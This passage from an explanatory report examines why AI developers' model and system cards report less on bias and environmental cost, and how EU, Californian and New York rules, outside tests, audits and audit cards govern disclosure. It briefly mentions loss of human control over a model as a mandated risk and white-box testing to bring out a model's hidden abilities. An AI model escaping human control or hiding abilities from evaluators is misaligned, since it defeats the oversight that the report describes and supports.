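The companies' safety frameworks and the White House and Seoul commitments listed dangerous-capability tests for them to run. A company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often ran only if they helped sell the product or affected business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Frameworks are voluntary, but a company that skips a promised weapons test breaks its own public policy. Few companies had made similar promises about bias. The timing also fits this explanation, since bias scores fell in 2024, after the main commitments and the first frameworks appeared in the second half of 2023.

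Environmental reporting had mostly collapsed before the White House commitments of July 2023, so they do not explain most of its decline. The commitments also asked companies to discuss fairness and bias. None of the interviewees quoted in the paper blamed dangerous-capability tests, but the interviewers' examples of possible barriers included only time, legal risk, reputational damage and lack of resources.

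To test this explanation, researchers could compare each company's bias reporting before and after it adopted a framework, using companies without one as a comparison group. Reuel and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Lawsuits and bad publicity

A company may withhold a bad result for fear of embarrassment or legal trouble. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting was weakest where bad results could hurt a company's reputation or attract regulators.

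But fear of bad publicity can also lead to more testing. Sensitive content was the best-covered subject, and a university interviewee explained that companies see toxic output as a risk to their reputation, but thought bias and unequal performance were less closely tied to it. This makes sense, because one offensive answer can spread as a screenshot, while no single user can see a difference in accuracy between two groups.

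Developers also publish results that sound much worse than a poor score on a bias benchmark. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk. These announcements at least suggest that the company has a powerful product and is being careful with it, whereas a large carbon footprint suggests neither, so companies have less reason to publish it. Yet Meta kept publishing its emissions, including 11,390 tons for the Llama 3 family, so it evidently found the risk to its reputation tolerable.

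The evidence on legal risk is weaker. The known lawsuits over training data give companies a reason to hide their sources but don't explain why a company would stop publishing bias tests. A company's lawyers might worry that someone could use a bad bias score in a discrimination case, but none of the quoted interviewees mentioned such a case.

### American politics

One interviewee, a company employee, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay".

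On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and listed unconscious bias and intersectionality among the concepts it objected to. A company that hoped to sell to the government therefore had a reason not to advertise tests of how its model treats people of different races and genders.

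The order came too late to explain the decline. Bias scores had already fallen sharply in the third quarter of 2024, before Trump won the election that November. In the quarter when he signed the order, they were at their highest in more than two years. Those scores do not rule out an effect, because developers probably wrote many of that quarter's reports before they could react to the order. Any effect would mostly appear in later documents, which the study does not cover.

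Politics may have changed the kind of bias that companies report on. Disclosing evaluations was one way the order allowed suppliers to demonstrate neutrality, which gave them a reason to publish tests of political even-handedness. The interviewee used the word "downplay", which could mean that the company had stopped testing for bias or only that it had stopped talking about it.

### Who writes the documents

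Two of the model card's creators lost their jobs at Google soon after they proposed it. Gebru and Mitchell co-led the company's ethical AI team. In 2020, they wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental cost, with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had both worked on data statements. Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for its employees' names to be removed. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its security rules by moving files out of the company.

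When they left, Google lost two of the strongest advocates of this kind of reporting. But it still published a model card and a datasheet with PaLM in 2022, and its average of 1.30 across the seven subjects is the highest of any developer in the study. Google's reporting declined later, and Meta and Anthropic reported less even though neither company had dismissed the researchers.

A broader version of this explanation is more plausible. Researchers wrote the GPT-3 paper for other researchers, who expect a discussion of limitations. A system card accompanies a commercial product, and product, legal and safety staff all have an interest in its contents. If few fairness specialists take part, their tests may be the first ones cut when time is short. Comparing the credits in successive cards from the same company could test this, but Reuel and colleagues looked only at the reports' contents.

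### Replacement or addition

The explanations based on safety frameworks and on staffing don't rule out another, that developers added chapters on dangerous capabilities as their documents grew longer and cut little to make room. The 2026 system cards are long enough to hold both kinds of material, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card still has a section on bias. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which adopted safety frameworks early, averaged 2.0, 1.47 and 1.22 for bias reporting, compared with 0.70 for all 186 models. These averages include releases from before the frameworks, so bias reporting could have fallen afterward. Still, the companies doing the most work on dangerous capabilities were not, on average, the ones reporting least on bias.

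Few developers on Hugging Face had reported fairness results, so chapters on dangerous capabilities had little such reporting to displace there. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) likewise describes information on fairness as "nearly non-existent" in the model cards examined, even though it is an explicit part of the documentation frameworks. Some cards mentioned possible biases without explaining how the developer had looked for them or tried to reduce them.

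The distinction between mentioning a problem and testing for it may explain a result that seems to contradict the decline. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that discrimination and toxicity made up over 44% of the risks developers reported, compared with 27% of the harms recorded in news reports. But a warning that a model may be biased would score only 1 on Reuel and colleagues' scale, and a developer can copy it from one card to the next without running a test.

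The best argument for replacement is that staff time is limited. A company can easily add pages to a report, but its staff can design and run only so many evaluations before a release. If managers moved them from bias to biological weapons, the bias section could survive with older or simpler tests. The vague remarks in Meta's newest report would fit this explanation and a loss of interest equally well.

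Scoring the dangerous-capability tests in the same 186 release reports on the same scale would help separate these possibilities. If a company's bias score usually fell in the release where its danger score rose, replacement would be the more likely explanation, especially if companies without danger tests showed no such fall. Most of the decline in environmental-cost reporting happened before the first safety frameworks existed, so it is already fairly clear that commercial secrecy explains it better than competition from danger chapters does.

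## Legal duties and outside checks

A developer that loses interest in a subject can drop it from a voluntary document. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require parts of both the model card and the system card, but much of that information goes to regulators or business customers rather than the public.

### What the EU requires for every general-purpose model

The AI Act gives companies that supply general-purpose models four main duties, set out in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*:

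- They keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They inform the customers who build the model into their own AI systems.
- They adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
- They publish a summary of the training content.

Only the summary has to be public. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

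Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content of the documentation for regulators, and Annex XII sets it for customers. Annex XII requires the intended tasks, the usage policy, the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the data, among other items. It does not require test results, although Article 53 requires developers to give customers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

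A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Companies can show that they comply with their duties by following the code, and those that don't follow it must show compliance another way. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

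### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* that covers what both annexes require of every model. Boxes beside each field show whether the answer is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. The level of detail often depends on the recipient. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters and training tokens to two significant figures, while customers get only a parameter range and no token count. The public gets only the broad band in the training summary.

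The form restores some of the template's Intended Use section. Developers describe the model's uses in about 200 words and the kinds of AI system it suits in up to 300. In both fields, they can describe either what the model is for or what it is not for, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted both. A developer can therefore fill in the field on uses correctly by listing only prohibited ones, as many usage policies already do.

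Other old subjects return in documentation that the public can't see. Developers record the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, a figure that had almost disappeared from public documents. They also describe, in about 200 words, their measures against identifiable biases in the training data. Only regulators can request these answers, and they don't receive them automatically. The AI Office must give a legal basis for each request and can ask only for what it strictly needs, so regulators may never see some of them.

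The form has no field for error rates, overall or by group. The maker of a hiring tool could still ask a developer how well its model judges older applicants' qualifications. Under the code, developers should normally answer within 14 days if a customer needs the information to understand the model's relevant limits or to comply with the Act. But developers can protect trade secrets, and the code does not clearly require them to run new tests.

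### The report on systemic risk

Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put the model on the European market. They can remove from the report only what national security law requires them to. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Developers normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

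The Model Report resembles a system card, but with more of the evidence an outside reader would need. It includes:

- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and how it decided to proceed
- foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the relevant tests, with the method of scoring, the steps taken to get the model's best performance and any human scores for comparison
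- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports from outside evaluators

Several of these items were missing from the 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues scored. The random samples are especially useful because a developer could otherwise pick flattering examples.

The public is entitled to much less. Developers need only publish a summarised version "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. A published system card could probably serve as this summary, but the code does not require a document as long as Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards.

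Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists discrimination, privacy and the environment only as examples of subjects to consider when looking for other systemic risks. A company must analyse discrimination in the same depth only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. The code's requirements are therefore stronger for dangerous capabilities than for fairness. Bias reporting fell in 2024, a year before the code came out, so the code cannot have caused the fall, but it gives companies little reason to reverse it.

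### How the European documents match the 2019 card

The table combines the form, the Model Report and the published training summary. The entries for tests and risks apply only to models with systemic risk.

| 2019 section | Closest European counterpart | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Name, release date, architecture, approximate size | Customers, and regulators on request |
| Intended use | Intended or restricted uses, usage policy, suitable kinds of system | Customers, and regulators on request |
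| Factors | No field | – |
| Metrics | How the developer scored its systemic-risk tests | AI Office |
| Evaluation data | The tests and tasks, with random samples | AI Office |
| Training data: basic description | Type, origin and cleaning of the data | Customers, and regulators on request |
| Training data: details | Amount, selection and measures against bias | Regulators only, on request |
| Training data: summary | Summary of training content | The public |
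| Quantitative analyses | Results of systemic-risk tests | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Ethical considerations | Estimates of systemic risk, and safeguards | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Caveats and recommendations | Limits of the safeguards, and conditions that would undermine the case for release | AI Office |

People affected by a model are entitled to little beyond the training summary and whatever the developer publishes about systemic risk. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing more of the form.

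The AI Office can now enforce all these duties for new models, but its first formal requests concerned training summaries. Anyone can tell when a training summary is missing, but outsiders can't see most of a confidential Model Report, so they have to rely on the AI Office to notice if it is incomplete or wrong.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that gives its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

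Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their safety frameworks. A company can include all of this in a model card or system card instead of a separate report.

The first list of items could appear on a 2019 model card, and the additional items for large companies come from the system card. The law does not require companies to report error rates or results for different groups. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hiring model that unfairly rejected thousands of older applicants would not meet this definition, no matter how many employers used it.

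Large developers give California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It may be hard to prove a statement false if the evidence is inside the company.

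The European and Californian rules overlap, so a company can prepare for both at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European code and to a lesser extent on SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on the approach of California's SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under the California law. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. That would address a weakness in SB 53, which requires large companies to report how far outside evaluators were involved but not to hire any.

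### Outside tests

Developers still write most of these documents themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card depends on its writer's integrity. The most common outside check is a test before release, which the developer then describes in its system card. For example, the Opus 5.5 card includes a summary by METR that Anthropic could edit.

If outside testers find a dangerous capability, the finding is convincing even when they had little time, because they have seen the model do something harmful. If they find nothing, the result depends heavily on their access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model:

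- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal information, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which can make test results less noisy.
- With white-box access, they can examine the model's full internal workings and train it further to bring out hidden abilities.

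Testers also need information about the model and enough time. The European code requires outside evaluations for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. The code doesn't specify how deep testers' access must be, since "appropriate" can mean anything from best practice to methods beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates and deeper access for models much more capable than their predecessors.

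Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A tester could leak ways to get around a model's safeguards, or use its word probabilities to work out details of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site document rooms, which other industries already use. These measures take staff time, but they weaken the argument that the need for secrecy rules out serious testing.

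The code also protects some evaluators who test a model after its release. If they follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators can publicly contradict a system card, but only after people have begun using the model.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding evaluators from outside organisations in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies followed, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

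Evaluators who spend months inside a company could see much that a short test misses. They could compare a system card with all the internal results, including those the company left out, and find out how managers responded to bad news. They could also follow models that the company uses internally but never releases.

The terms determine how much evaluators could confirm to the public. An evaluator who can't attend the relevant meetings won't know why the company went ahead with a release, and one who needs permission to publish may be unable to correct a misleading card. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also grow reluctant to embarrass them. The pledges are promising, but readers can't judge them properly without knowing what the evaluators may see, who pays them and what they may publish.

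### Frontier audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with secure access to non-public information verify companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. Besides a model's test results, the auditors could examine computing records, internal uses of AI and how a company makes decisions, and they could interview its staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them.

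Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so an audit can make a false claim harder to sustain but can't guarantee that the company has hidden nothing important.

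An audit could also go out of date within days if the company changed the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, and they want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

An auditor who depends on a company's fees also has reason to avoid displeasing it. The proposal includes disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though people with experience of testing are also most likely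 to know what auditors need.

The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Worse performance for one group of people could count as unintended behaviour, but the proposal's summary does not mention it. An auditor could confirm every safety claim in a system card without checking whether the model works equally well for men and women.

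### Audit cards

Readers also need to know how far to trust an outside report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators disclose their expertise, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. These disclosures could go in a separate card or in a section of a system card.

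Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some written by developers and some by outsiders. For each subject, a report got 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of the methods | 1.10 |
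| Review of the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid the evaluators | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing on access, and 17 contained nothing on how evaluators were selected or paid. All seven reports from the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored 0 on selection and payment. Readers of those seven reports could not rule out a conflict of interest from the text alone. This does not mean that anything improper happened, and a government institute has different incentives from a paid contractor.

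An audit card would help readers spot a weak evaluation, such as a two-day test with the safeguards switched on. It can't show that the evaluators did the work well or described it truthfully. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thorough the reporting was, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. The audit card has the same weakness as the model card, because the people who did the work fill it in.

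### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards depend less on one writer because software assembles them from results that many organisations have published. For each result, Reuel and colleagues show whether the details needed to repeat the test are available, how completely the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports agree. A summary view gives policymakers the main caveats in plain language, while a research view includes the technical settings.

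Reuel and colleagues found only 10.7% of the information they looked for on the typical benchmark. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for agents, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. Buyers of AI agents may therefore have fewer independent results to consult, even though agents can take actions that are hard to undo.

Evaluation Cards can show that two published scores differ, but not which one is right. The 5% threshold ignores how much scores vary by chance, so the system may flag a random difference on a small test and miss a real one on a large test. The system also relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship with the developer. Since it uses only public results, it can't reveal tests that a company ran but never published. An embedded evaluator or an auditor with access to internal records would be more likely to find them.
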